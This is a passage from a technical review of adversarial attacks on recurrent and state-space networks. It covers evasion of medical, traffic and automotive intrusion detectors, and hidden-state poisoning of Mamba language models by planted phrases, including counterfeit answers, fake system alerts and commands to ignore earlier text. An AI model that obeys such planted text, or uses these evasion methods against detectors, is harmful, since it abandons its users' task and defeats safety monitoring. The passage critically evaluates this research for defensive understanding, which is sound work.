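Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified reviews as positive or negative. They flipped its classification of every one of 2,000 training reviews by replacing, on average, 9.18 of a review's 71.06 words, or 13%. The network had classified all its training reviews correctly but only 78% of the test reviews, so it had probably memorised much of the training set. They give no attack results for the test reviews.

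They also did not analyse where the replaced words stood. In the one example they printed, changing the first word of a ten-word negative review to "Excellent" was enough to change the classification. This LSTM's readout was the mean of all its states, and the first word can influence every one of them. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the end of a sequence is especially vulnerable.

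Their second experiment gives a hint about where attacks strike. They trained a small network on artificial sequences in which each output depended on the input one or two steps earlier. To change the outputs at steps 5 and 8, the attack made important changes only to the inputs at steps 4 and 6. These positions matched the dependence in the training data and were at neither the start nor the end of the sequence.

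### A free choice among 912 entries

Sun and colleagues came closer to asking where a recurrent network is weakest. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of critical-care records from one American hospital between 2001 and 2012. After preprocessing they had 37,559 patient records, and 11.1% of the patients had died. For each patient whom the LSTM classified correctly, they searched for an altered record that reversed the prediction with few and small changes:

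```
minimise   max(score of current class − score of other class, 0)
           + λ · (sum of the absolute changes to all entries)
```

The first term falls to zero when the prediction flips. The second penalizes every change, wherever it is in the table, so the attack is not designed to favor any hour. A larger λ leads to fewer but bigger changes. The researchers ran the attack with several values of λ and kept the result that best combined few changed entries with a small maximum change.

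In the individual records the researchers plotted, most changes fell in the recent hours. For more than half of the patients whose survival the network had correctly predicted, changing 3% of the entries by less than 0.15 each flipped the prediction to death. Flipping predictions from death to survival was harder, perhaps partly because the researchers trained on equal numbers of survivors and patients who died, which makes a network more likely to predict death. Even without an attack, only 41% of its predictions of death were correct, so many survivors were probably close to the threshold.

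It is tempting to conclude that the LSTM's memory fades and that the attack found the unfaded part. There are several reasons for caution.

The search method can exaggerate differences between positions. After each step, the algorithm cancels any change smaller than λ, so an entry with a modest derivative may never change. Suppose an entry needs at least half the influence of the strongest entry to pass this threshold. In an encoder with a contraction factor of 0.9, a measurement six steps before the last one has 53% of its influence and passes, while a measurement seven steps before has 48% and doesn't. The attack would change only the last seven hours, although influence declines smoothly across all 48.

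At least half the records begin with 16 hours or more of filler, which also distorts Sun and colleagues' population-wide maps of how often the attack changed each entry. If the network ignores filler, changing it does not help the attack, so the map would show far fewer changes in the early hours even if the network were equally sensitive to every real measurement. Restricting the map to patients with a full 48 hours of data would remove this problem.

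Giving recent measurements more weight may also be justified. For a patient who died, the final rows may describe the hours just before death, and any good model would rely heavily on them. Attacking a feedforward network trained on the same records would help distinguish the two explanations, but Sun and colleagues attacked only the LSTM.

Carbon dioxide pressure, albumin and glucose were most sensitive in the final hour, while respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium tended to be more sensitive earlier. If everything in the state faded at the same rate, all 19 variables would be more sensitive towards the end. An LSTM can keep different variables for different lengths of time, so the earlier sensitivity is compatible with recurrence, but it shows that the latest value does not always matter most.

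In the two patients whose records the researchers discuss, a sodium reading that was too high between hours 38 and 44 pushed the prediction towards survival, while one that was too high at hour 48 pushed it towards death. This would happen if the network responded to a rise in sodium, because it would compare the later reading with the earlier one. An attacker could then make the rise look larger by lowering the earlier reading or raising the later one.

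### Attacking a sequence before it is complete

Sun and colleagues could see a whole record before they changed anything. On a live signal, the attacker has to alter each item as it arrives, can't go back to earlier ones and doesn't know what comes next.

The step-by-step attack of Deka and colleagues works within these limits by pushing the current state towards the wrong class at each step. For one of their sine waves, they compared this attack with an optimiser given the entire signal. The two perturbations changed sign at about the same times and fooled the network equally well, but the step-by-step one moved the output towards the wrong class sooner.

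The method also worked on larger networks. A plain RNN that read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time fell from 96% accuracy to 61% when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and to 30% at 0.1. A GRU that recognised activities from motion sensors misclassified every attacked recording of sitting or standing, but only 21% of the recordings of lying down. Sitting and standing produce similar sensor readings, so a small change was enough to make the network confuse them. Because the attack perturbs every step, these figures don't show which steps caused the errors.

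Deka and colleagues also proved that two states separated by an early disturbance keep moving apart without further interference if the update stretches differences in every direction. For a plain RNN, they give a condition on the weights that would guarantee such stretching in every possible state, but no weights can satisfy it, because states confined between −1 and 1 can't move apart for ever. For example, with one coordinate, a recurrent weight u and no input, the condition requires cosh²(uh) < u for every h between −1 and 1. At h = 1 the left side is at least 1 + u², which is always larger than u.

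Stretching can still happen in part of the range, where it can make an early perturbation lead to a later error. The earlier encoder, h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t), has resting points near 0.957 and −0.957. It enlarges small differences when the new state lies between about −0.71 and 0.71, and shrinks them outside that range. The table shows two runs whose first inputs differ by 0.04 and whose later inputs are all zero.

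| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| First input −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.31 | −0.55 | −0.80 | −0.92 |

By step 8, the early change of 0.04 has moved the states 1.84 apart. The same change made at step 8 would move the state by only about 0.006, so the early change has almost 300 times the effect. In this example, an attacker who could choose any step would attack at the beginning, before the state has settled. The damage is barely visible during the first few steps, and an alarm that checks for large jumps in the state would probably miss it.

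Many systems give an output at every step. This gives an attacker a further reason to act early, because each change also affects later outputs through the hidden state. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) studies attacks on such systems in which the attacker wants a particular output at each step. One target is an LSTM that predicts hourly whether a hospital patient will die.

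One paper compared attackers that differ in how far they look ahead. A greedy attacker considers only the current output. A clairvoyant attacker knows all future inputs, which is impossible in practice but gives an upper limit. The paper's own method, the predictive attack, uses a second network to forecast the next inputs and takes them into account when choosing the current change. At the largest budgets tested, its success rate averaged 98% of the clairvoyant attacker's and was 1.38 times the greedy attacker's.

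Looking ahead helps the attacker because the state takes time to reverse. Suppose the attacker can add at most 0.15 per step to a one-coordinate encoder with a recurrent weight of 0.9. After the attacker has pushed down for a long time, the state is 1.5 below its normal value. If the desired output then changes and the attacker starts pushing up, the state needs seven steps to get above normal. An attacker who knew about the change in advance could have started earlier.

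The table gives the share of steps at which the model produced the output the attacker wanted. The budgets ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 and the tasks differ in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The middle column gives results for forecasts degraded by mixing in 40% random values.

| Task | Predictive | Predictive, spoiled forecasts | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, every hour | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
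| Clothing images, column by column | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits, column by column | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Identifying people by their walk | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Planning helped the attacker most against the hospital model, and poor forecasts hardly reduced the advantage. When Joe and colleagues replaced the forecasts with inputs drawn at random from past data, the attack still reached 93% of the predictive attack's success on average. Most of the benefit therefore comes from taking the hidden state into account, not from knowing future inputs. However, when the task was identifying people by their walk, poor forecasts made planning worse than the greedy approach.

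In another test, the attacker wanted errors only in the last quarter of the sequence, such as from hour 36 in the hospital task. When the objective ignored earlier outputs, errors appeared in them too, as a side effect of the attacker's preparatory changes. When the objective also penalised these early errors, they became rarer and the late ones remained. An attacker can thus prepare an error while the outputs still look largely normal. But the attacker could also alter the inputs in the last quarter, so the test doesn't measure how much of the late damage came from early changes.

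These results assume access to the model's weights. When Joe and colleagues computed the changes on a substitute network of the same design, success fell from 0.85 to 0.75 for the hospital model and from 0.88 to 0.47 for the clothing images. The calculation was fast enough for the hospital model, taking 0.03 seconds when inputs arrived an hour apart. For a model that steers a car, it took 0.25 seconds, longer than the 0.03 seconds between camera images.

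### Are recurrent classifiers harder to attack?

All of these attacks use derivatives, and all succeed on at least some tasks. But Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *TSFool* that gradient attacks designed for feedforward networks perform poorly on recurrent classifiers of time series. They say this is because the loop in a recurrent network prevents direct differentiation, and unfolding it becomes slow and hard to scale when the series is long.

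The TSFool paper's own results give little support to its claim that recurrence makes gradient attacks less effective. On ten datasets, six gradient attacks borrowed from image classification succeeded between 70% and 84% of the time, compared with 88% for TSFool, the paper's new method. The fastest of the six took 0.0018 seconds per example, and TSFool took 0.023. The experiment included no feedforward classifier for comparison, so it can't show that recurrence reduced the older attacks' success. The tiny derivatives for early inputs in an encoder that forgets quickly would be a better reason than recurrence itself to expect gradient attacks to work poorly.

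TSFool's clearer advantage is that its changes are hard to notice. The method looks for a series that the network already misclassifies although it closely resembles others of its true class. It then takes a similar, correctly classified series and moves it towards the first one until the prediction flips. The average change was 4.6% of the data's range, compared with 37% for the fast gradient sign method. One older gradient attack came close at 5.2% but was over 100 times slower. TSFool shifts the whole series towards another one, so it doesn't search for weak positions either.

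Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, compared four kinds of model. They attacked each on six datasets, and for each they trained a detector of the same design to recognise altered series. Their score combines how badly the model classifies altered series with how badly the detector recognises them, and it is high only if both fail. The table averages their scores over the six datasets, for an ordinary gradient attack and for one that also tries to fool the detector.

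| Model | Type | Ordinary attack | Concealed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Transformer | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| RNNAttention | recurrent, with attention | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| S4 | state space | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| ResCNN | convolutional | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Neither column suggests that recurrent models are the easiest to attack. Under the concealed attack, the two recurrent encoders, RNNAttention and S4, differ more from each other than S4 does from the Transformer or the convolutional network. RNNAttention's low score may reflect a good detector rather than a robust classifier, because the score doesn't separate the two. Sokerin and colleagues also report the best result over many attack settings for each model, so the models did not all face the same attack budget.

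### Altered inputs that protect the ones after them

An attacker can also leave the decisive input untouched. *TEAM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested this on systems that classify network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. The recurrent detectors read flows, each a summary of one connection, in groups of eight and classified each flow. The researchers altered the first six flows in a group of attacks, left the last two as they were, and optimised the changes so that the detector would classify all eight as normal.

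They computed the changes using a substitute network trained on half of the data, not the detector's own weights. The table gives results for an LSTM detector and an LSTM substitute on NSL-KDD, a standard dataset. The figures are percentages of unaltered attack flows that the detector classified as normal traffic.

| Kind of attack | Seventh flow, before | Seventh flow, after | Eighth flow, before | Eighth flow, after |
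|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 21.8 | 49.8 | 21.2 | 33.5 |
| Probing | 25.8 | 42.1 | 26.2 | 41.4 |
| Break-ins | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 92.7 |

For denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, the altered flows more than doubled the share of seventh flows that escaped detection, raising it by 28 percentage points. The share for eighth flows rose by 12 points. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about one point by the fifth unaltered flow. For probing, in which an intruder looks for weaknesses, the effect was nearly as large on the eighth flow as on the seventh. The detector already missed almost all break-ins, so the share that escaped could barely increase.

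Other pairs of networks gave less consistent results. The NSL-KDD results contain 54 comparisons, covering three kinds of attack, three detectors, three substitutes and two positions. In 22 of them, the altered flows made later flows easier to detect. In the worst case for the attacker, with a GRU as the substitute for an LSTM, the share of seventh probing flows that escaped detection fell from 26% to 5%. Liu and colleagues report a maximum increase of over 95%, but the largest increase on NSL-KDD was 28 points, so the 95% figure must come from their other dataset, CIC-IDS2017.

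Carry-over between altered flows can also hinder the attacker. Each altered flow changes the detector's state before it reads the next, so alterations that would work individually can together change the state too much. Liu and colleagues saw this when they tried an older method that ignored recurrence. The detectors misclassified most of its altered probing flows as denial-of-service attacks. To fix this, they enlarged the substitute's recurrent weights, so that the attack had to work on a network that depended more on earlier flows. With a GRU as both substitute and detector, this raised the success rate for altered denial-of-service flows from 59% to 100%.

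Intrusion detectors in cars show a related effect. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked six detectors that monitor messages between a car's components. Four of them were LSTMs or GRUs that predict each message from the 39 before it and raise an alarm if the prediction is far off. When an altered message gets through, it becomes part of the input for the next 39 predictions. One detector was a feedforward network that examined each message alone, so earlier messages couldn't influence it. It also missed more than 99.9% of replays of old but valid messages, even when the attacker made no attempt at evasion.

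The attacks reduced detection by up to 60% when the attacker had full access to the detector, but sometimes made the malicious messages easier to spot when the attacker knew less. Longari and colleagues found that detectors trained to reconstruct their input resisted the attacks better than those trained to predict the next message. The reconstruction detectors included both the feedforward network and an LSTM, so the training task may have mattered more than recurrence.

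### State or window?

In a recurrent detector that reads flows in order, an earlier flow can affect a later verdict only through the hidden state. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore real cases of hidden-state corruption. But the same carry-over could occur without a hidden state if a feedforward network received all eight flows at once and classified the last. A comparison with such a network would show whether recurrence makes the problem worse. Similarly, if the car detectors start each 40-message window from an empty state, an altered message has no influence after it leaves the window, however long the network could otherwise retain it.

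Most of these studies record only the final decisions. Deka and colleagues plotted the path of the state under attack, but only for a GRU whose state has two coordinates. Final decisions alone cannot show whether a wrong verdict on the seventh flow came from a large shift in the state or a tiny one in a direction that strongly affects the decision. Researchers could distinguish these by running the network on the original and altered sequences, measuring the distance between the two states at every step, and then giving both runs identical inputs until the distance disappears.

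Tests that give the attacker an equal budget in each part of the sequence are just as rare. *ARB4WM* compared attacks on the two halves of an episode, but its agents acted at every step. For a classifier that uses only the final state, a fair test would let the attacker change the same number of entries, by the same maximum amount, in each part of the sequence. With the hospital records, the test could use only patients with complete records and let the attacker change any 27 entries within one six-hour block, by at most 0.15 each. Moving the block from the first six hours to the last would show how many predictions flip at each position. Repeating the test with a feedforward network would show how much of the pattern comes from the data.

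Even that would measure only shifts in the output. Detecting lost information takes a recall test, as in experiments on Mamba language models.

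## Can a short input erase what a recurrent model has stored?

How much Mamba forgets depends on its input text, so anyone who writes part of that text has some control over what the model forgets. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether a short phrase can overwrite most of the hidden state this way. The attacker plants the phrase in a document that a model will process later, such as a scientific paper uploaded to a literature-review tool. In the simplest version, the attacker writes the phrase in ordinary language and needs no access to the model's weights.

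### How a phrase can overwrite the state

The argument starts from the state space update, h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t. If L more tokens follow a text that left the state h_t, the new state has two parts:

```
h_{t+L} = (A_{t+L} ... A_{t+1}) h_t                          old content
          + Σ_j (A_{t+L} ... A_{t+j+1}) B_{t+j} x_{t+j}      the L new writes
```

Le Mercier and colleagues compare the sizes of the two parts:

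1. Suppose every token in the phrase has a large step size, so that none of its transition factors exceeds some number ρ below 1.
2. After L such tokens, at most a share ρ^L of the old state remains.
3. Suppose the last token makes the largest write, of length m. No later token in the phrase fades it, so it enters the state at full strength.

The old content is smaller than this write once ρ^L ‖h_t‖ < m. Solving for the length of the phrase gives:

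```
L > log(‖h_t‖ / m) / (−log ρ)
```

For example, suppose the old state has length 10, the last write has length 0.5, and ρ is 0.3. A factor of 0.3 corresponds to a step size of 1.2 in a coordinate with A = −1.

| Tokens read | Share of the old state left | Length of the old content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 3 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.007 |

Three tokens are enough to make the old content smaller than the last write. After six, the last write is almost 70 times as large as the old content. Making the old content smaller than the last write would take 29 tokens with ρ = 0.9 and 299 with ρ = 0.99.

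The inequality shows that the new input dominates the state, which is weaker than showing that it erases the old content. A write of length 20 would satisfy the inequality before the old state had faded at all. The old information disappears only if ρ^L is small. The earlier tokens of the phrase also write to the state, and at ρ = 0.3 these writes can cancel at most 43% of the last one. Above ρ = 0.5, the proof doesn't rule out complete cancellation by a long enough phrase.

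Le Mercier and colleagues compared the state in the first of Mamba's 64 layers after an abstract followed by a phrase with the state after the phrase alone. With six nonsense tokens as the phrase, the cosine similarity between the two states reached 0.997. Some of the abstract could still remain at this similarity, because the part of one state at right angles to the other can be about 8% as long as the part along it, over 100 times the 0.07% in the example. Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether content was erased or buried under a large write.

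The argument is harder to apply to deeper blocks. Their inputs depend on everything the model has read so far, so the same token can have a large step size after one text and a small one after another. Each block also multiplies its recurrent output by a projection of the current token, and Le Mercier and colleagues say that theory alone can't determine how much this reduces the damage.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) describes the same mechanism in terms of the spectral radius of the transition matrix, which in Mamba is the largest transition factor. It reports that an attacker who uses gradients to drive this radius towards zero can shorten Mamba's memory from millions of tokens to dozens without setting off alarms that check only the output. Memory shrinks to a few dozen tokens well before the factor nears zero. At 0.96 per token, only 36% of the old content remains after 25 tokens.

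### Overwriting compared with fading

Ordinary fading follows the same formula, with ρ much closer to 1. Since all of Mamba's transition factors are below 1, the proof applies to any text that is long enough. An attack differs from ordinary fading in its speed. If harmless prose has a factor of 0.999 per token, 99.4% of the old state remains after six tokens, and reducing it to 0.07% takes about 7,200 tokens. Showing that Mamba has a special weakness therefore requires measuring how small the factors of real phrases are.

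When the transition matrix is fixed, the amount of fading depends only on the number of steps. Dadwal proves in *The Illusion of State* that memory after k steps decays as k^(m−1) ρ^k. Here ρ is the spectral radius, and m now denotes the size of the dominant Jordan block, a group of coordinates that share a decay rate and feed into one another, rather than the length of a write. When m is above 1, the factor k^(m−1) can delay the decay. In a diagonal model m is 1, so the decay is geometric. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, attribute the usual bias towards recent inputs to decay values that collapse into a narrow range during training.

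Overwriting may also erase the slow coordinates that fading leaves intact. With A = −1, a single token with a step size of 1.2 cuts even content that tiny step sizes had preserved to 30% of its previous size, much as a closing forget gate does in an LSTM. Such a jump in step size may also have contributed to Mamba's collapse when a single row of noise replaced the end of an image. S4 uses the same matrices at every step, so no choice of tokens can speed up the decay, although a large write can still outweigh the old content.

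Erasure should remove only information that came before the phrase, whereas a phrase that merely confused the model would probably worsen answers about text on both sides. Asking about both sides would help distinguish these explanations, but Le Mercier and colleagues asked only about text before the phrase.

### A recall test with 120 abstracts

Their benchmark, RoBench-25, consists of 120 abstracts from papers at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, each with one question whose answer is "true" and one whose answer is "false". The abstracts were too recent to be in the models' training data. Each prompt contained a target abstract, the attack phrase, six unrelated abstracts and the two questions about the target, in that order. The unrelated abstracts add about 1,560 tokens, so the model's memory of the target fades even without an attack. The researchers ran 120 draws per condition,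 using each abstract as the target once.

They converted accuracy to a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers:

```
score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)
```

Without an attack, Mamba-2.8b scored 0.242, or 149 correct answers out of 240. Its average score over seven attack phrases was about 0.09, or roughly 131 correct answers. The 62% relative drop in score amounts to about 18 questions.

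Le Mercier and colleagues repeated the test with a warning at the start of the prompt, a reminder before the questions, or both. Over all four versions, five of the phrases lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. These losses were statistically significant after a correction for testing seven phrases. The other two phrases lowered accuracy by less than two points each, which was not significant.

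All five effective phrases included a fake answer, as if the model had already replied to something. The other two phrases, a plain command and a fake system alert, did not.

The losses are harder to interpret because Mamba remembered little even without an attack, which left little to erase. Its accuracy without an attack was 61.5% over all four versions, and by the researchers' test, the probability of guessing this well is less than one in a trillion. The test assumes that the 960 answers are independent, but they come from the same 240 questions asked four times. With 240 independent answers, 61.5% would still be about 3.6 standard errors above chance, so Mamba clearly remembered something.

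The first comparison model was Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size as Mamba-2.8b and trained on the same text. It scored close to zero even without an attack, so the 41% improvement that Le Mercier and colleagues report when the phrases are added is almost uninformative. They then added SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer that scored 1.000 without an attack and never fell below 0.983 with one. A Transformer can therefore resist the phrases, but SmolLM3, unlike Mamba-2.8b and Pythia, had also been trained to follow instructions. That training might teach a model of any architecture to ignore a fake answer.

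Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They know of no openly available instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size, and they base their claim about architecture on the mechanism rather than on this comparison. It would also be fairer to compare Mamba-2.8b with an untuned Transformer that answers about 60% of the questions correctly without an attack.

### Does the meaning of the phrase matter?

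If the phrases work by shrinking transition factors, a harmless phrase with similar factors should do as much damage as a hostile one. Le Mercier and colleagues tested many variants on Mamba, which had a baseline accuracy of 59.2%. A counterfeit answer saying that the earlier content had been deleted lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. A version saying that the content was safe and would be kept still lowered it by 5.4 points. They conclude that the form of the phrase accounts for most of the effect.

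The full list of results weakens that conclusion. In eight pairs of counterfeit answers, one version announces forgetting or deletion and the other announces remembering or keeping. The forgetting version did more damage in every pair, with an average drop of 4.9 points compared with 2.1 for the remembering version. Four neutral sentences, on subjects such as a lighthouse and an orchestra, caused an average drop of about one point. In another group of short phrases, however, the benign version did slightly more damage than the average hostile one.

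Each of these scores comes from 240 questions and has a standard error of about three points, so only the averages are worth comparing. The search that produced the list also selected for damaging phrases, which probably exaggerates the difference. Even so, meaning seems to account for a good part of the loss. Perhaps Mamba partly follows or repeats what the phrase says. Words with different meanings can also have different step sizes, so these results are still compatible with overwriting. Comparing the transition factors of the two versions in each pair would be a better test.

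### Evidence from inside the network

Overwriting the first block's state was a poor predictor of recall failure. Le Mercier and colleagues optimised phrases to overwrite this state and got the cosine similarity above 0.998, higher than with the six nonsense tokens, yet most of these phrases harmed recall less than the plain-language ones did. They describe an overwritten first block as necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack. Their results show that it isn't sufficient, but to show that it's necessary they would need phrases that leave the first block's state intact and consistently fail to harm recall.

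The researchers then tested whether the length of each block's output vector just after the phrase was a better predictor of recall. In blocks 28 to 37, longer outputs correlated with lower recall scores, most strongly in block 29 (−0.97). Earlier research had located factual associations in Mamba's middle layers, and the researchers suggest that the attack corrupts facts there after overwriting the first state.

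The −0.97 figure comes from only eight conditions (the seven phrases and the prompt without one), and it depends on a scoring error that the same paper reports. For the fake system alert, the original code cut the first letter off every answer, leaving "rue" or "alse", and counted all 960 answers as wrong. The corrected accuracy is 59.7%, close to the 61.5% without an attack. Yet this phrase produced the longest output in block 29, at 12.06 compared with 9.49 without a phrase.

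The published correlation matches the scores for prompts with a reminder only if the alert phrase is still scored as zero. With the corrected scores, the correlation is only about −0.1 to −0.4, depending on the version of the prompt. Without the alert phrase, the other seven conditions again give about −0.94 with the reminder. Block 29 may therefore carry a real signal for some phrases, but its output length doesn't explain nearly all the variation in recall, contrary to what Le Mercier and colleagues claim.

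In block 31, every phrase lengthened the output considerably. Even the plain command, which barely affected recall, raised the length from 11.52 to 13.78, slightly more than one of the five effective phrases did. Part of what the researchers measured may be the model's response to an abrupt change of text.

They also optimised phrases to lengthen block 29's output vector. The best one lowered the recall score to 0.117, below the scores for six of the seven plain phrases. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers chose the internal signal first and then observed the damage. However, a new phrase changes many things in the network at once, and the longer vector could be a side effect of whatever causes the failure. As Le Mercier and colleagues note, a causal test would keep the text fixed and change only the vector's length. If recall fell when they lengthened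 the vector, and recovered under attack when they shortened it, the evidence that length causes the failure would be much stronger.

### What happens when a model also has attention?

Jamba-1.7-Mini is a 52-billion-parameter language model in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers and the eighth is an attention layer. The attention layers could in principle recover information that the Mamba layers have lost. Jamba scored at least 0.992 with all seven phrases and all four versions of the prompt. As with SmolLM3, instruction training may have contributed to this resistance.

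Only one attack phrase made Jamba collapse on the benchmark, and it contained a special token that marks the end of a text. The same phrase also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure Transformer, to zero, while three instruction-tuned Transformers resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues write that this failure is probably not specific to recurrent state poisoning, but their abstract states that Jamba collapses under some attack phrases, "whereas pure Transformers do not".

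Even the collapse may be partly a scoring error. The researchers attribute Mamba's score of zero for the special token alone to a flaw in their answer extraction. The code dropped special tokens when it decoded the text but still counted their characters when it looked for the start of the answer, so it could have cut off entire answers from Pythia and Jamba as well.

Jamba did worse on a second benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injections, which measures how well instructions hidden in a text divert a model from its assigned task. Le Mercier and colleagues used three tasks, including spam detection. They first inserted the hostile instruction alone, then put different kinds of text before it. The table gives the attack's success on a scale from 0 to 1.

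| Text before the hostile instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Command to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Counterfeit answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

With all three combined, success rose by 0.253 on Jamba and by 0.107 on the smaller Llama, and fell by 0.107 on the larger one. The Llamas are pure Transformers, and Le Mercier and colleagues take the contrast as evidence of a weakness in Jamba's recurrent layers.

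The separate rows make that reading doubtful. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the command to ignore earlier text backfired, and the researchers attribute the overall fall to this in a footnote. The counterfeit answer alone raised success by a relative 46% on that model and 45% on Jamba, though the absolute increase was larger on Jamba (0.223 compared with 0.126). It had hardly any effect on the smaller Llama, and two Transformers that differ this much are a poor baseline for judging the effect of architecture.

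The benchmark also measures only which instruction a model follows, and a model can switch to a new task while still remembering its original one perfectly. In the recall test, similar phrases barely affected Jamba's access to earlier facts. The phrases may have weakened the original instruction in the recurrent layers, while attention could still retrieve a fact needed to answer a question. Asking Jamba to state its original task after a successful attack would test this.

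In *CLASP*, a later paper about a detector for such phrases, the same researchers make a more cautious claim about hybrids (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026). In a table, they rate the danger to hybrids as negligible from the attack alone and high when a hostile instruction follows. For Transformers, they rate that combination as medium. These ratings fit the measurements better than the abstract's claim of a collapse.

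### Mamba-2 and Nemotron

The theoretical argument also applies to Mamba-2, where a single factor multiplies every coordinate in a head, so a small factor shrinks them all by the same proportion. But an attacker has to affect many heads at once, because a head whose factor stays near 1 keeps what it has stored. Some heads lose almost nothing over 8,000 tokens of ordinary text, and the proof guarantees overwriting of the full state only if the phrase makes the factors small in those heads too.

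Le Mercier and colleagues seem wrong to suggest that the original Mamba doesn't present this difficulty. Mamba computes a separate step size for each channel, so an attacker has to affect many channels at once there too.

Mamba-2-2.7b scored only 0.117 without an attack. With the seven original attack phrases, its scores ranged from 0.058 to 0.267 and averaged 0.133, slightly better than without an attack. The researchers then used another language model to look for stronger phrases. Of the 95 they tried, 37 reduced the score to zero, and all 37 contained a counterfeit answer.

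A score of 0.117 means 134 correct answers out of 240, about 1.8 standard errors above chance. So the "total collapse" that Le Mercier and colleagues report is a drop from slightly above chance to chance or slightly below it. Counterfeit answers do seem to affect Mamba-2, since chance alone would produce far fewer zeros. But the model recalled so little to begin with that the experiment can't show how much stored information a phrase can destroy.

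The harmless variants also suggest another explanation. A counterfeit answer that remarked on the weather scored 0.017, but the score was 0.175 when the researchers attributed the same remark to the user. Mamba-2, like Mamba-2.8b, had no instruction training, and such models tend to continue patterns in the text, so an irrelevant answer may have served as a bad example. This could happen even if the state lost no information, and a Transformer with similar training might make the same mistake.

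Nemotron-3-Nano has much better recall, so it is a more informative test of Mamba-2 layers in a working system. It has 30 billion parameters and combines 23 Mamba-2 layers with six attention layers. It scored 0.892 without an attack, between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the seven phrases, and 0.958 with the special token that coincided with Jamba's collapse.

Only the fake system alert lowered Nemotron's score. The score fell to 0.683, about 25 more wrong answers out of 240, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If the alert worked by overwriting recurrent states, it should have hurt the purely recurrent models most, but it had almost no effect on Mamba, and Mamba-2 got its highest score with it. Unlike those models, Nemotron was trained to follow instructions, so it may have followed the alert's instruction to disregard everything above it.

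## What reduces the weakness, and what can be proved about it?

Fast forgetting limits the damage an attacker can do over a whole sequence, but it also makes the last inputs dominate. Suppose an attacker can change each input to the one-coordinate encoder h_t = 0.9 h_{t-1} + x_t by at most 0.01. Changing only the last input moves the final state by up to 0.01 in either direction, so the state can vary over a width of 0.02. Changing every input moves it by up to 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...), which approaches 0.1 as the sequence gets longer, so the width approaches 0.2. Contraction keeps the total shift below 0.1 for a sequence of any length, because the early errors fade along with the early inputs.

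The table gives the width over 48 steps for different recurrent weights.

| Recurrent weight | First input changed | Last input changed | Last five changed | All 48 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.00014 | 0.02 | 0.082 | 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.960 |

Slower decay evens out the influence of inputs at different positions and raises their total influence. Faster decay helps against an attacker who alters the whole record, but it does nothing about the last input and little about the last few, so it is a poor defence against sparse attacks like the one on the hospital records, which changed about 3% of the entries.

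Part of the increase in the total width is only a change of scale, because true inputs accumulate in the same way as errors. If the encoder keeps a running average instead, h_t = a h_{t-1} + (1 − a) x_t, the total width never exceeds 0.02, and the last input contributes only 0.002 of it at a = 0.9 and 0.0002 at a = 0.99. But averaging reduces the effect of a true late reading as much as that of a false one, so the encoder responds slowly to real changes. After a lasting change in a patient's condition, the average takes seven hours to move halfway to its new value at a = 0.9. At a = 0.99 it takes 69 hours, which is longer than the record.

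Pooling and attention readouts partly avoid this weakness by using all the states instead of only the last one. Other remedies change how the memory works, train the network on attacked inputs, or screen the text before it reaches the network.

### Fixing two coordinates of the state

If slow decay were the only aim, a state space model could set all its decay factors close to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this has a cost of its own, over-smoothing. With A_min as the smallest decay factor at any step, T as the length of the sequence and b_t as the content that step t offers to the state, their Theorem 4.2 gives:

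```
max |h_t − h_s|  ≤  (1 − A_min^(T−1)) · max |b_t − b_s|
```

The theorem assumes that each decay factor and the step size add up to at most 1 and that the contents spread around zero. For 100 steps with A_min = 0.999, the states at any two steps differ by at most 9% of the largest difference between contents. With A_min = 0.9, this limit is nearly 100%. Slow decay therefore makes the states at different steps hard to tell apart, but fast decay loses the early inputs.

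A layer could avoid both problems by having some decay factors near 0 and others near 1, but in over 60% of the channels that Wang and colleagues examined, the largest and smallest factors were less than 0.5 apart. Their remedy, polarization, fixes the decay factor at 1 for the first coordinate of each channel's state and at 0 for the last, and trains the rest. The first coordinate then sums all its inputs without decay, and the last holds only the input from the current token.

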